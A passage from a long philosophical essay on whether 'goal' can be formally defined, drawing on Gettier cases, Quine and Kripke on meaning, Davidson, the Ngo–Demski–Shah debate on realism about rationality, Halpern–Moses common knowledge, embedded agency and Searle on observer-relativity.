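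Ernest Sosa replaced sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby possible situation where the person holds it. Juan Comesaña's counterexample is a Halloween party whose host doesn't want Michael to find it. Judy gives every guest the correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move. Michael never comes, and one guest who gets his directions from Judy seems to know where the party is. But he very nearly wore a realistic Michael costume, and if he had, the party would have moved and his belief would have been false. A defender of safety can reply that this possibility isn't "nearby", but then has to explain "nearby" without mentioning knowledge. Timothy Williamson thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether the belief is safe.

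Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, explained why the repairs kept failing. Any definition of knowledge as true belief plus an ingredient that makes truth likely without guaranteeing it allows for cases in which someone has the ingredient but a false belief. Changing such a case so that the belief is true, for a reason unconnected with the ingredient, produces a new counterexample.

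Alvin Plantinga thought that true belief becomes knowledge when the person's faculties work properly in a suitable environment. Zagzebski imagines Mary, who looks across a dim living room, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and believes her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother and her husband is elsewhere, so her belief is false, though her eyes are working as well as they do when she gets it right. If her husband were on the other side of the room, where she couldn't see him, her belief would be true and her faculties would be working just as before, but she still wouldn't know he was there.

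One way to escape the recipe is to choose a condition that guarantees truth. A few philosophers say that nobody is ever justified in a false belief, which means that we have far fewer justified beliefs than we thought. Others add the condition that the belief is not true by luck. But a man who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it knows what he read, even though he has those true beliefs only because he was lucky. These philosophers therefore have to say which kind of luck matters, again without mentioning knowledge.

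Williamson concluded in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge cannot be analyzed into simpler parts. He considers it one of the most basic mental states and uses it to explain concepts such as evidence, which he identifies with everything a person knows. Knowledge still requires truth, but no list of such requirements is sufficient for it. His argument rests mainly on how well theories work when they begin with knowledge, and it allows knowledge to be treated mathematically. Geometers state axioms about points without defining "point" in simpler terms, and formal logics of knowledge can treat "knows" the same way.

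Zagzebski's recipe doesn't transfer directly to goals. It works because knowledge requires truth, which depends on the world outside the believer, whereas a person can want a job without getting it. Achieving a goal is more like knowledge. If the heating breaks down on a sunny morning and the room reaches 20 degrees anyway, the thermostat didn't bring that about. Definitions of optimization can exclude this kind of luck, as Nozick and Sosa tried to exclude it from knowledge, by asking what would have happened in other situations, but then someone has to decide which situations count.

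### Meaning

The arguments about meaning apply more directly to goals. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes "rabbit". But "attached part of a rabbit" fits equally well, because whenever one is present, so is the other. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it.

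The linguist can't settle the translation by pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the question uses the local phrase for "is the same as". A rival linguist can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as" and still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine concluded that two linguists could write complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentences in incompatible ways. He didn't think any hidden fact made one manual right.

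Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar doubt about our own words. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit both rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* emphasizes that the skeptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The skeptic asks what makes it the case that you meant the sum, and you may cite any fact about yourself, physical or mental. But each rule you use to interpret another needs its own interpretation. If you say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together, the skeptic can ask how you know that by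 "count" you didn't mean some operation that matches counting only for small heaps.

The most promising answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to say "125" if anyone asked, just as a glass that never breaks is still disposed to shatter if a rock hits it. One of Kripke's objections is that your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to take in during your lifetime. A rule that agrees with addition except on those numbers would fit all your dispositions too.

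Idealizing doesn't fix this, because nobody knows what you would say if you had a much larger brain and lived as long as you needed. The larger brain might drive you insane or lead you to answer by a rule like quus. We could exclude those outcomes by stipulating that the idealized you carries out your present intentions for the plus sign, but that assumes you have a definite intention to add, which is what the skeptic asked us to establish.

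People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a woman regularly says that 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function, when we want to say that she means plus and adds badly. We can't discard her wrong answers without already knowing which answers are right. More generally, Kripke thought that what you mean by a word determines how you ought to use it, while a disposition determines only how you will use it. He also argued that the skeptic can't be answered by saying that plus is the simpler rule. Simplicity can help us choose between two accounts of the facts, but the skeptic is asking what fact either account describes.

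Philosophers still disagree about how to answer. Some defend improved versions of the dispositional account. The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein is to stop looking for a fact about the individual and let us say that someone means plus if her answers agree often enough with those of her community. Boghossian holds in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that there are facts about meaning, but that we can't reduce them to facts of another kind.

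Boghossian also argues that the skeptic's doubts apply to thoughts and intentions as much as to words. Some philosophers think words get their meaning from thoughts, and others think the reverse, but on either view a skeptic can't undermine one without undermining the other. An intention is about the closest thing a person has to a goal. If nothing about me settles whether I meant plus or quus, then nothing settles whether I intend to keep a room at 20 degrees always, or only in the circumstances I will live to encounter. And if Boghossian's own view is true of goals, people can have definite goals even though no formula can derive them from physical facts.

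Kripke's problem is to say what makes someone's plus sign stand for addition and not for another function. The problem doesn't come from the definition of addition, which is as precise as any in mathematics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem similarly leaves open what makes a utility function describe a particular person or machine.

However, computability has the same gap. A pocket calculator is finite and sometimes breaks down, and Kripke used this to argue that its physical workings alone don't settle which function it computes. People don't generally count this against Turing's definition. Kripke's argument therefore counts against a definition of goals only if the gap matters more for goals than for computation, which it probably does. Turing could prove theorems about what machines can and can't do without saying which function any physical object computes, but a person worried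 about an AI system wants to know which goal that system has.

### Trading beliefs against goals

Levine's pizza drone could have had either an odd goal or a bad map, and other actions have rival explanations too. Chalmers gives the standard principle behind this, which is roughly that a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. A different goal can therefore explain the same action if we change the beliefs to match.

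Suppose a chess player gives checkmate. We would normally say that she wants to win and believes that checkmate wins the game, but the move also fits a player who wants to lose and believes that checkmate loses. Watching more games wouldn't tell us which description is right, because either way she would try to give checkmate and avoid receiving it. Even if she says she wanted to win, she might have the words "win" and "lose" reversed.

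We reject the second description because we assume that people who play a game usually know its rules and want ordinary things from it, not because her behavior rules it out.

Numerical beliefs and goals allow the same trade. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and we describe her as assigning a probability of 0.5 to rain. The expected utility of each action is then

0.5 × (its utility if it rains) + 0.5 × (its utility if it stays dry).

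Someone else describes her as assigning 0.1 to rain, but multiplies all her utilities for rainy outcomes by 5 and all those for dry outcomes by 5/9. Since 0.1 × 5 and 0.9 × 5/9 both equal 0.5, every action has the same expected utility as in the first description. Both descriptions predict the same decision about the umbrella, the same bets on the weather, and the same change of mind after she reads a forecast. They differ on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she cares about what happens when it rains.

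Decision theorists usually rule out the second description by assuming that an outcome, such as having an extra ten dollars, is worth as much to Anna in the rain as in the sun. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is about her goals, and we have to make it before we can learn her beliefs from her choices. Computer scientists have since proved a more general result about inferring preferences from behavior.

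Evidence from inside the system might remove some of this freedom. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Researchers can come closer to this with AI systems than with people. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network on the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

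If we can find out in this way what a system believes about the board, we have less room to explain its odd moves by odd beliefs. But researchers still have to decide which internal activity counts as a belief about the board. Chalmers considers two kinds of answer. The first is that a state represents whatever it reliably carries information about, which works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. The second is that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with, which often leaves several interpretations open. He thinks we have nothing close to a complete theory, and that it isn't obvious whether one is possible.

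### Davidson's argument from rationality

The assumption that people are mostly reasonable, which ruled out the backward chess player, is central to a famous argument that the American philosopher Donald Davidson made in *Mental Events* (1970). Davidson claimed first that physical and mental events cause one another. For example, an approaching ship can cause a man to believe that one is approaching. Davidson also held that strict laws govern all causation, yet he denied that any strict law covers mental events as such.

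In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, McGinn explains that a strict law has no exceptions, while looser generalizations hold only with a certain probability or other things being equal. "People who want coffee and believe there is some in the kitchen go to the kitchen" is a loose generalization, because it fails for people who are too tired or are avoiding someone there.

Davidson denied that any strict law could tie a kind of physical state to a kind of belief or desire, because we attribute beliefs and desires under a requirement that has no counterpart in physics. He compared attributing beliefs to measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. We don't test this rule each time we use a ruler, because without it we wouldn't be measuring length. Similarly, we can't credit people with beliefs and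 desires unless we take these to be largely consistent and sensible. If new evidence makes someone look absurd under our interpretation, we revise the interpretation. Physicists have no reason to make the states of a brain look sensible, so we apply the two kinds of description by different standards.

He gave the example of defining, without any mental terms, what it is to believe that there is life on Mars. We might start by saying that a man believes this if he says "yes" when asked. But his answer indicates the belief only if he understands the question and means to answer it. Each proviso we add to deal with an exception needs another, which mentions the mind again. A definition of "goal" can easily run into the same problem. We might say that a system has a certain goal if it would bring the outcome about, provided that it notices the opportunity, isn't mistaken about the means, and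 has no other goal that matters more to it.

Davidson held that each mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself a physical event, and that strict laws apply to it when it is described in physical terms. If he is right, a researcher could correctly identify the circuit that constitutes one machine's goal and still have no general rule for finding another machine's goal.

Many philosophers find the argument hard to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes Davidson's support for it as "loose ruminations" about rationality. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, objects that the argument mixes two ways of understanding the ideal of rationality and fails if we keep to either one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* suggests that the real issue is how far we must rely on our own, perhaps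 parochial, idea of what is reasonable when we explain other people's actions.

Even if the argument succeeds, a useful definition may still be possible. Biology has many good definitions despite having few strict laws. Some standards of rationality already have exact statements, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that preferences not run in a circle. But nobody has stated exactly when to conclude that a system violates such a standard and when to conclude that we have misread its goals. This choice hardly arises for a thermostat, but it arises constantly for people and probably will for AI systems whose behavior is complicated enough to need explaining.

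### The reply from explication

The main reply is that the philosophers who failed to define knowledge held themselves to a stricter standard than a formal theory of goals requires. They wanted conditions that fit the everyday word "know" in every possible case, so one imaginary county full of fake barns was enough to refute a proposal. A formal theory needs only what Carnap asked for, a replacement that is similar enough to the old concept and more useful. Nearly every concept fails the stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on knowledge notes that few interesting concepts have turned out to have a traditional analysis, and it questions whether anyone could give one for "hydrogen" or "animal", which chemists and zoologists study successfully without one.

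This reply largely answers the argument from Gettier cases. Such cases depend on unusual coincidences, and a replacement for "knowledge" could misclassify all of them and still be useful. The failure to find a perfect definition of the everyday word "knowledge" is therefore only weak evidence that "goal" can't have a good technical definition.

But philosophers have also tried to replace the ordinary concept of knowledge, without much more agreement. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people need the concept to pick out reliable informants. He built an account to suit that purpose and accepted that it would conflict with intuition in some cases. Hilary Kornblith proposed in 2002 that we study knowledge as scientists study other natural kinds, starting with clear examples and expecting some intuitions to be wrong. Both accounts are close to explications in Carnap's sense, and neither has won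 general acceptance. Computer scientists use formal logics of knowledge for particular purposes, but these haven't settled what should replace the ordinary concept.

There is also no standard account of why a word or thought stands for one thing and not another. Shannon's measure of information succeeded partly because he set meaning aside. Logicians can state exactly how the truth of a sentence depends on what its words stand for, but they take what the words stand for as given. Chalmers thinks that AI researchers may have to engineer new categories to replace "belief" and "desire".

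Explication is also a weaker answer to Quine and Kripke than to Gettier, because Quine's and Kripke's arguments don't depend on how people ordinarily use a word. The two descriptions of Anna are equally exact, and anyone who gives "goal" a technical definition still has to choose between them or count them as equivalent. We could choose by convention, either by requiring that utilities not depend on the weather or by always preferring the simplest combination of beliefs and goals that fits the evidence. Such a choice isn't wrong in itself, since scientists also had to choose a zero point for temperature. But converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer, whereas changing the convention about Anna changes what we say she cares about.

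How accurate a definition needs to be also depends on what we want it for. In everyday life, we could probably treat knowledge as justified true belief for years without meeting a case like Smith's coins. AI safety researchers who want Wentworth's "True Names" can't rely on such cases being rare, because training a system to score well on a definition may produce counterexamples that a philosopher would have had to invent.

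## The case for an intermediate or divided answer

Some researchers reject the choice between classing "goal" as a mathematical concept and classing it as a mental one. One view is that goals and rationality resemble evolutionary fitness, which has a mathematical theory but no formula for the fitness of a particular animal. Another is that the concepts in both groups have a part that people have formalized and a part that they haven't, so we should compare the parts.

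### Momentum and fitness

Ngo's debate with Kosoy grew out of a contrast he drew in 2018 between momentum and fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. The formula works for a marble and for a planet, and physicists can prove, for instance, that a collision leaves total momentum unchanged. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants that an organism of a given kind leaves on average. Biologists can explain very little without it, but none of them can write down a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits. Ngo thought no such equation existed, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body, all its genes and its entire environment.

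Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the mindset in which intelligence is like momentum. He expected intelligence to be more like evolutionary fitness, partly because human brains, human concepts and artificial neural networks are all messy. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* describes the debate that followed, in which people disagree even about what the dispute is.

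A theory of fitness can calculate how a population will change from how many offspring its members leave, but it can't explain why they leave that many. Suppose half the beetles in a population are green and leave three surviving offspring each, while the brown half leave one each. If offspring inherit their parents' color, three quarters of the next generation will be green. The Price equation, a general result in evolutionary theory, gives the same answer. It equates the change in the green share with the covariance between being green and number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Here that is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The calculation is exact, but the reason green beetles leave three offspring depends on the color of the local leaves and the eyesight of the local birds, which biologists have to learn by observation.

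Kosoy thought the contrast between momentum and fitness was misleading. Fitness has a usable definition as long as "descendant" does, and scientists often build successful mathematical models on fuzzy concepts, such as "atom" in physics and "demand" in economics. Even momentum is not well defined in some of the curved spacetimes that general relativity allows. Ngo replied that we could equally well define intelligence as average performance on a broad set of tasks. Such a definition specifies how to measure something, but he wanted a model of how it works.

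Goals resemble fitness in the beetle example fairly well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is exact about an agent whose preferences we already know, but we still have to find those preferences. The main difference is that biologists can count offspring, while nobody can count preferences in the same way, because a person's choices fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. Inferring goals is like estimating fitness when biologists see only the later generations and have to guess who was whose parent.

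### Whether perfect rationality makes sense

Ngo later decided that he had conflated two questions: how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be, and whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, usually called perfect rationality. He now thought the disagreement was about the second. One person can be more intelligent than another even if no one could be perfectly intelligent, just as one beetle can be fitter than another even if no beetle could be perfectly fit. Ngo doubted that "perfect fitness" means anything, even to someone who knows the whole theory of evolution. A beetle with unlimited offspring would soon change the environment in which we measured its fitness.

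This matters because much of the theory of agents starts with idealized agents that have unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the best-known example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is an imaginary agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It discards the programs that don't match its observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every such environment, but no computer could run it.

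Ngo compared research on AIXI to Einstein's thought experiments about what happens close to the speed of light, which taught Einstein a great deal. But he doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining animals close to perfect fitness, though he allowed that Thomas Malthus had done something similar by working out what happens to a population in the long run. He advised studying how intelligence functions in the cases we have. Physicists found the laws that connect voltage, current and resistance before they knew about electrons, and those laws helped them find out what electricity is.

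Demski agreed that the emphasis on perfect rationality may be a mistake, but he didn't think the field was making it. Researchers inherited the ideal from decision theory, and he thought they were trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need it. Ngo answered that this approach won't make much progress if the ideal is incoherent to begin with.

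Ngo later wrote, in a comment on a post by Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind doesn't refute his earlier arguments, but he can no longer be cited as someone who holds them.

### Whether an imprecise theory is worth having

Demski's main reply was that rationality probably is closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this is no reason to give up on a theory. Biologists consider fitness important without worrying much about how real it is. They find it useful because it has a place in the theory of evolution, and Demski wants to find the corresponding theory for agents. He suggested that a pessimist should compare rationality with something much looser than fitness, such as the bystander effect, people's tendency to help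 less in an emergency when others are present.

Shah objected that a theory of this kind would not support enough further work. People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume the result is the sum without thinking about the machine code, and the author of the machine code can ignore the transistors. Nobody could explain a search engine in terms of individual logic gates, but engineers can build one on top of them because each layer does almost exactly what the next layer needs.

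Errors in a theory's predictions can accumulate quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each prediction holds 95 percent of the time and that a device works only if 20 predictions all hold. If they fail independently, the device works 36 percent of the time, and a machine that needs 20 such devices almost never works. If each prediction instead fails once in a million times, the device works 99.998 percent of the time and the machine 99.96 percent.

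According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support anything two levels above them. This is a problem for AI safety because real AI systems are at least that far above the theories. The page distinguishes Shah's position from Ngo's original one. Ngo doubted that there was a good mathematical theory to discover, whereas Shah mainly doubted that the theories people are likely to find would help make AI systems safe.

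Demski pointed out that biologists have already used fitness to build a substantial theory, kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Shah accepted that theories of evolution can give precise predictions when someone can estimate fitness well. On that view, a theory's precision depends partly on how well we can measure its inputs, which is where theories of goals are weakest.

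Another participant, Daniel Filan, thought that even very loose theories can be useful. Management advice seems to make companies more productive, and the founders of the United States used a theory of liberty to design a government. Shah counted both as cases of building one level up. Filan also noted that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because designers allow for it. If three copies of a component each work 95 percent of the time and fail independently, their majority vote is right 99.3 percent of the time. But a designer has to know roughly how often things fail, and Shah would be surprised if theories of rationality came with useful limits on their errors.

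Demski also had a different idea of how a theory could make us confident. Computer security experts usually work without an exact model of the attacker. They look for an argument for a system's security that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality wouldn't justify much confidence in them. This seems to be their real disagreement, and it is hard to resolve without an example of such an argument for an AI system.

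The three therefore expected different things from research on agents. In 2018 Ngo expected general truths, such as that agents with more computing power will do better in new environments, which he considered too vague to help with safety. Demski expects concepts that support rough predictions about real systems and make people less confused when they design them. Shah expects some interesting observations about AI but thinks it is more useful to study current systems directly. He compares this to understanding antidepressants, where someone should study what happens when an animal takes one rather than what makes animals fit.

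Mateusz Bagiński, replying to Alex_Altair, suggested that a theory of agents might look like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. He mentioned Kleiber's law, according to which an animal's energy use rises with the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Biologists found the pattern by measuring animals, and decades later Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from properties of the networks that carry nutrients around the body. If agents are like this, a mathematician working without observations might not know which regularities to explain.

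### Information and computation

The comparison with fitness suggests the second alternative, because it separates a theory from the inputs that someone has to supply. The two standard examples of successful formalization show the same separation.

Shannon's measure of information leaves out what messages mean. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap tried to measure that too. They proposed that a statement carries more information if it rules out more possibilities. Suppose there are four equally probable states of the weather, depending on whether it is raining and whether it is windy. "It is raining" rules out two of them and carries 1 bit of information. "It is raining and windy" rules out three and carries 2 bits. "It is raining or it isn't" rules out none and carries 0.

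But "it is raining and it isn't" rules out all four. Its probability is zero, so by the same formula it carries infinite information, which makes a contradiction the most informative thing anyone can say. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result. They thought a contradiction asserts too much to be true, and they were not trying to measure how useful a statement is to the listener. In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed counting only true statements as information, which removes the problem but requires us to know what is true before we can measure anything. Neither proposal has become a standard tool as Shannon's has. Both also take for granted which states of the weather each sentence describes, which is the part of meaning Quine and Kripke were worried about.

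Mathematicians agree on which functions are computable by a step-by-step procedure, but philosophers disagree about which physical objects compute them. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. A very simple one alternates between two states.

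To make a rock implement an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we watch the rock for four seconds. Heat, light and gravity constantly affect its atoms, so its physical state is slightly different each second. We call these states r1, r2, r3 and r4, and define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". The rock has then gone from A to B to A to B, as the automaton requires. A different grouping would make it follow a different automaton, and we can continue for as long as we like. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because if a rock runs every program, running the right one can't be what makes us different from rocks.

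Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's grouping describes only what the rock happened to do, while the rule of an automaton also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had kicked the rock after two seconds, it would have entered a physical state that isn't in either group, and nothing ensures that A would still have followed B. A computer built to alternate between A and B would keep doing so after a wide range of disturbances.

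This requirement is too weak by itself. Chalmers showed that an object can meet it for any automaton without inputs if the object contains a clock, which moves reliably through new states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He therefore added a requirement about parts. The state of a chess program, for example, includes the position of each piece, and the program stores these positions in separate places that affect one another in specific ways. An object implements the program only if it has corresponding separate parts that affect one another in the same ways, and a rock is extremely unlikely to have them.

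Many philosophers find some version of this reply convincing but disagree about the exact conditions. The dispute rarely matters to engineers, who decide for themselves which voltages in a chip count as 0 and which as 1.

### Knowledge in a computer network

Knowledge is on the list of failures, but part of it has been formalized. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows something if it is true in every situation compatible with what the person knows. This would be circular as a definition of the everyday word, and it didn't help with Gettier's cases. But once someone specifies which situations a person can't rule out, it gives exact rules for reasoning about what that person knows, including what they know about other people's knowledge.

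Computer scientists can specify those situations for a network. In Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the network that the processor can't tell apart from the actual one. The processor can't tell two states apart if its memory holds the same record in both.

Suppose processor P has a bit, which is 0 or 1, and sends it to processor Q over a line that sometimes loses messages. If the message arrives, Q automatically sends a reply, which the line may also lose. When the bit is 1, the network can end up in three states:

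| What happened | P's memory | Q's memory |
|---|---|---|
| The message got lost | bit is 1, no reply | nothing |
| The message arrived but the reply got lost | bit is 1, no reply | bit is 1 |
| The message and the reply both arrived | bit is 1, reply | bit is 1 |

There are three matching states in which the bit is 0. If the message was lost, Q's memory is empty. It would also be empty if P had sent a 0 and the line had lost it, so Q doesn't know the bit. If the message arrived, Q's memory fits only the last two rows, and the bit is 1 in both, so Q knows it.

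If the reply got lost, P's memory is the same as if the message had never arrived, so P doesn't know that Q knows the bit. If the reply arrived, P's memory fits only the last row, so P knows that Q knows the bit. But Q still doesn't know that P knows this, because Q's memory is the same whether or not its reply got through. P could acknowledge the reply, but then P wouldn't know whether the acknowledgment had arrived.

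A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that, strictly speaking, processors in practical systems can't attain common knowledge, and define weaker versions that are often attainable. Two armies that will attack only if each is certain that the other will attack have the same difficulty when their messengers might not get through, because each acknowledgment adds only one level of knowledge.

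This result is known as the Halpern–Moses paradox, because people seem to reach common knowledge all the time. According to *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), it led to a series of studies of weaker kinds of common knowledge suited to coordinating actions, and economists have also discussed it. The paper redefines common knowledge so that the usual analyses also work in changing situations where the traditional kind never arises. The formal concept therefore does well by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, since it led to an impossibility proof that would have been very hard to state with the everyday word "know", and researchers are still building on it.

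The drawback is that every knower knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If a fact holds in every state that a processor can't rule out, so does anything that follows from it. Suppose a processor's memory contains the number 8,051. In every state with that number in memory, the number is 83 times 97, so the processor knows its factors even if it has never calculated them. The same is true of a 600-digit number, and much of the encryption on the internet is secure only because nobody can find the factors of numbers that size. So in this sense of "know", every computer that receives an encryption key of this kind knows how to break it. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. They have proposed several ways to limit it, but none has become standard.

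The definition also depends on the list of possible states. The designer of a network can write this list down, because the network's rules determine it, but no one can do this for Henry and his barn. He counts as knowing that he is looking at a barn if the list leaves out states in which he is looking at a facade, and not otherwise. The formal theory is exact with either list, but it doesn't determine which list is right, and that is what the philosophers were arguing about.

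### Finding a maximum and being an optimizer

Optimization similarly divides into a mathematical and a physical sense. Mathematicians write "arg max" for the option with the highest score under a given function, and they have many theorems about when such an option exists and how quickly a program can find it.

It is less clear which physical objects are optimizers. A marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point without calculating anything. A thermostat keeps a room warm by making one comparison. A chess computer does more than either, since it searches possible moves for one with a high score, and the move it makes helps bring about checkmate.

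Demski has drawn a related distinction between selection and control. In selection, a process can try many candidates and keep the best, as a program does when it tests thousands of wing designs. In control, a system acts once and can't go back, as a guided missile does. He has complained that other researchers accept the distinction and then go back to talking about optimization as if it were one thing. Flint's definition of an optimizing system is meant to capture what the physical kinds have in common, but someone still has to specify the target and the disturbances the system should withstand.

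The designer's side also has a gap, which Demski and Garrabrant explain with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes in button presses and produces pictures on a screen, so he can compare what different presses would do and choose the best. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one, so she doesn't have the function from actions to outcomes that arg max needs.

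Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be sure that she will take the ten. To compare her options, she must work out what to expect if she took the five. The usual method is to divide the probability that she takes the five and gets a given result by the probability that she takes the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined.

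Using proofs instead of probabilities can lead to a worse problem, in which a program takes five dollars when it could take ten. Imagine a program that can refer to its own code and to the code of its world. It looks for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it proved the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". It would then take the five and get 5, so the first half would be true. It would not take the ten, so the second half would also be true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the program can establish this by reasoning about its own code. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, then one can prove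 the sentence. With enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody can yet say, even in theory, what optimization is for an agent inside its environment. Their examples support this but don't show that practical systems will make the mistake they describe. A chess program avoids it because it models the board but not the computer it runs on. The problem matters more for a system that has to predict its own behavior or that of its copies.

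### Whether this only moves the question

An obvious objection to the divided answer is that it changes the subject. People who doubted that goals could be formalized had no doubts about arg max. They wanted to know what makes it true that a particular machine has a particular goal, and dividing the concept doesn't answer that question. Worse, almost any concept has a part that we can make exact, and doing so may not help explain the rest, just as counting the brushstrokes in a painting doesn't help explain its beauty.

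A good answer to the second half of the complaint is that a formalized part should count only if it lets people prove or predict something they wanted to know about the informal concept. Halpern and Moses's definition passes this test because network designers want to know what each processor can find out about the others. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure does less well, and counting brushstrokes fails the test.

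The first half is harder to answer. The divided answer does show that the unsolved parts have something in common. We need to know what makes it true that a rock doesn't run a chess program, that a sentence describes the rain, or that a machine has one goal and not another. In each case we have an exact mathematical object and need to know when it describes a physical one, so an idea that works in one case may be worth trying in the others. For instance, we could adapt Chalmers's requirement about parts and say that a machine has a utility function only if separate parts of it represent the outcomes and their scores. That would exclude the marble, and the thermostat if it is simple enough.

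This also weakens a common objection to using computation as a precedent. An anonymous commenter on Alex_Altair's post suggests that computation may be a one-off, unusually easy to formalize, and that researchers who compare agents with it are assuming what they need to show. If Putnam's problem is still open, computation is less of an exception than it seems. But the commenter could still be right, because researchers may never find a comparably useful definition for agents. Alex_Altair says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and that after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory to check against reality.

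The formal parts of the other concepts have been most useful where someone could supply the missing part. Engineers who apply Shannon's formula can count how often each symbol occurs, and people who design chips and networks decide what the voltages and messages stand for. Similarly, the maker of a thermostat can tell us what it is for. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network, because its developers choose how to train it but don't write its goals into it, and they can't be sure which goals it has acquired. The mathematics of arg max applies only after someone has identified the function being maximized.

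## Whether dependence on an observer prevents a precise definition

If nobody can say which function a neural network maximizes without first interpreting the network, goals seem to depend partly on the interpreter. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, for instance, argued in 2025 that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This looks like a reason to group goals with the meaning of words like "gavagai", which a linguist has to interpret, rather than with arithmetic, where 83 times 97 is 8,051 no matter who multiplies.

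The argument works only if mental concepts depend on an observer while mathematical ones don't, and if this dependence prevents a precise definition.

### Searle on what depends on an observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle distinguished an object's intrinsic features from its observer-relative ones. Mass is intrinsic, since a stone has it whether or not anyone is around. Being a chair is observer-relative, because something in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it or regard it as one.

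Searle thought that computation is observer-relative too. A computer contains voltages, not 0s and 1s, and someone has to decide which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1. People could build a computer out of water pipes or trained pigeons, but they couldn't build a carburetor out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle put thermostats in the same class as carburetors. By his standard, whether something is a thermostat is more a matter of physical fact than whether it is a computer.

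Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, for much the same reason that Putnam's rock runs every finite automaton. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, one that specified what must cause what, could probably exclude the wall. But he thought a physical state would still count as a symbol only if somebody treated it as one. Other philosophers disagree. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) criticizes his arguments that the symbols in a computer are less than fully real.

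According to Preston, Searle held that what a mental state is about is an intrinsic feature of that state. So Searle took computation, but not mental content, to depend on an observer, which is the opposite of the sorting in the argument about goals.

If Searle is right that computation is observer-relative, then dependence on an observer doesn't prevent a precise definition, because computation has one of the most successful definitions in mathematics. But if he is wrong because a machine's causal structure settles what it computes, that structure might also settle what goals the machine has.

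### The four choices in a reference frame

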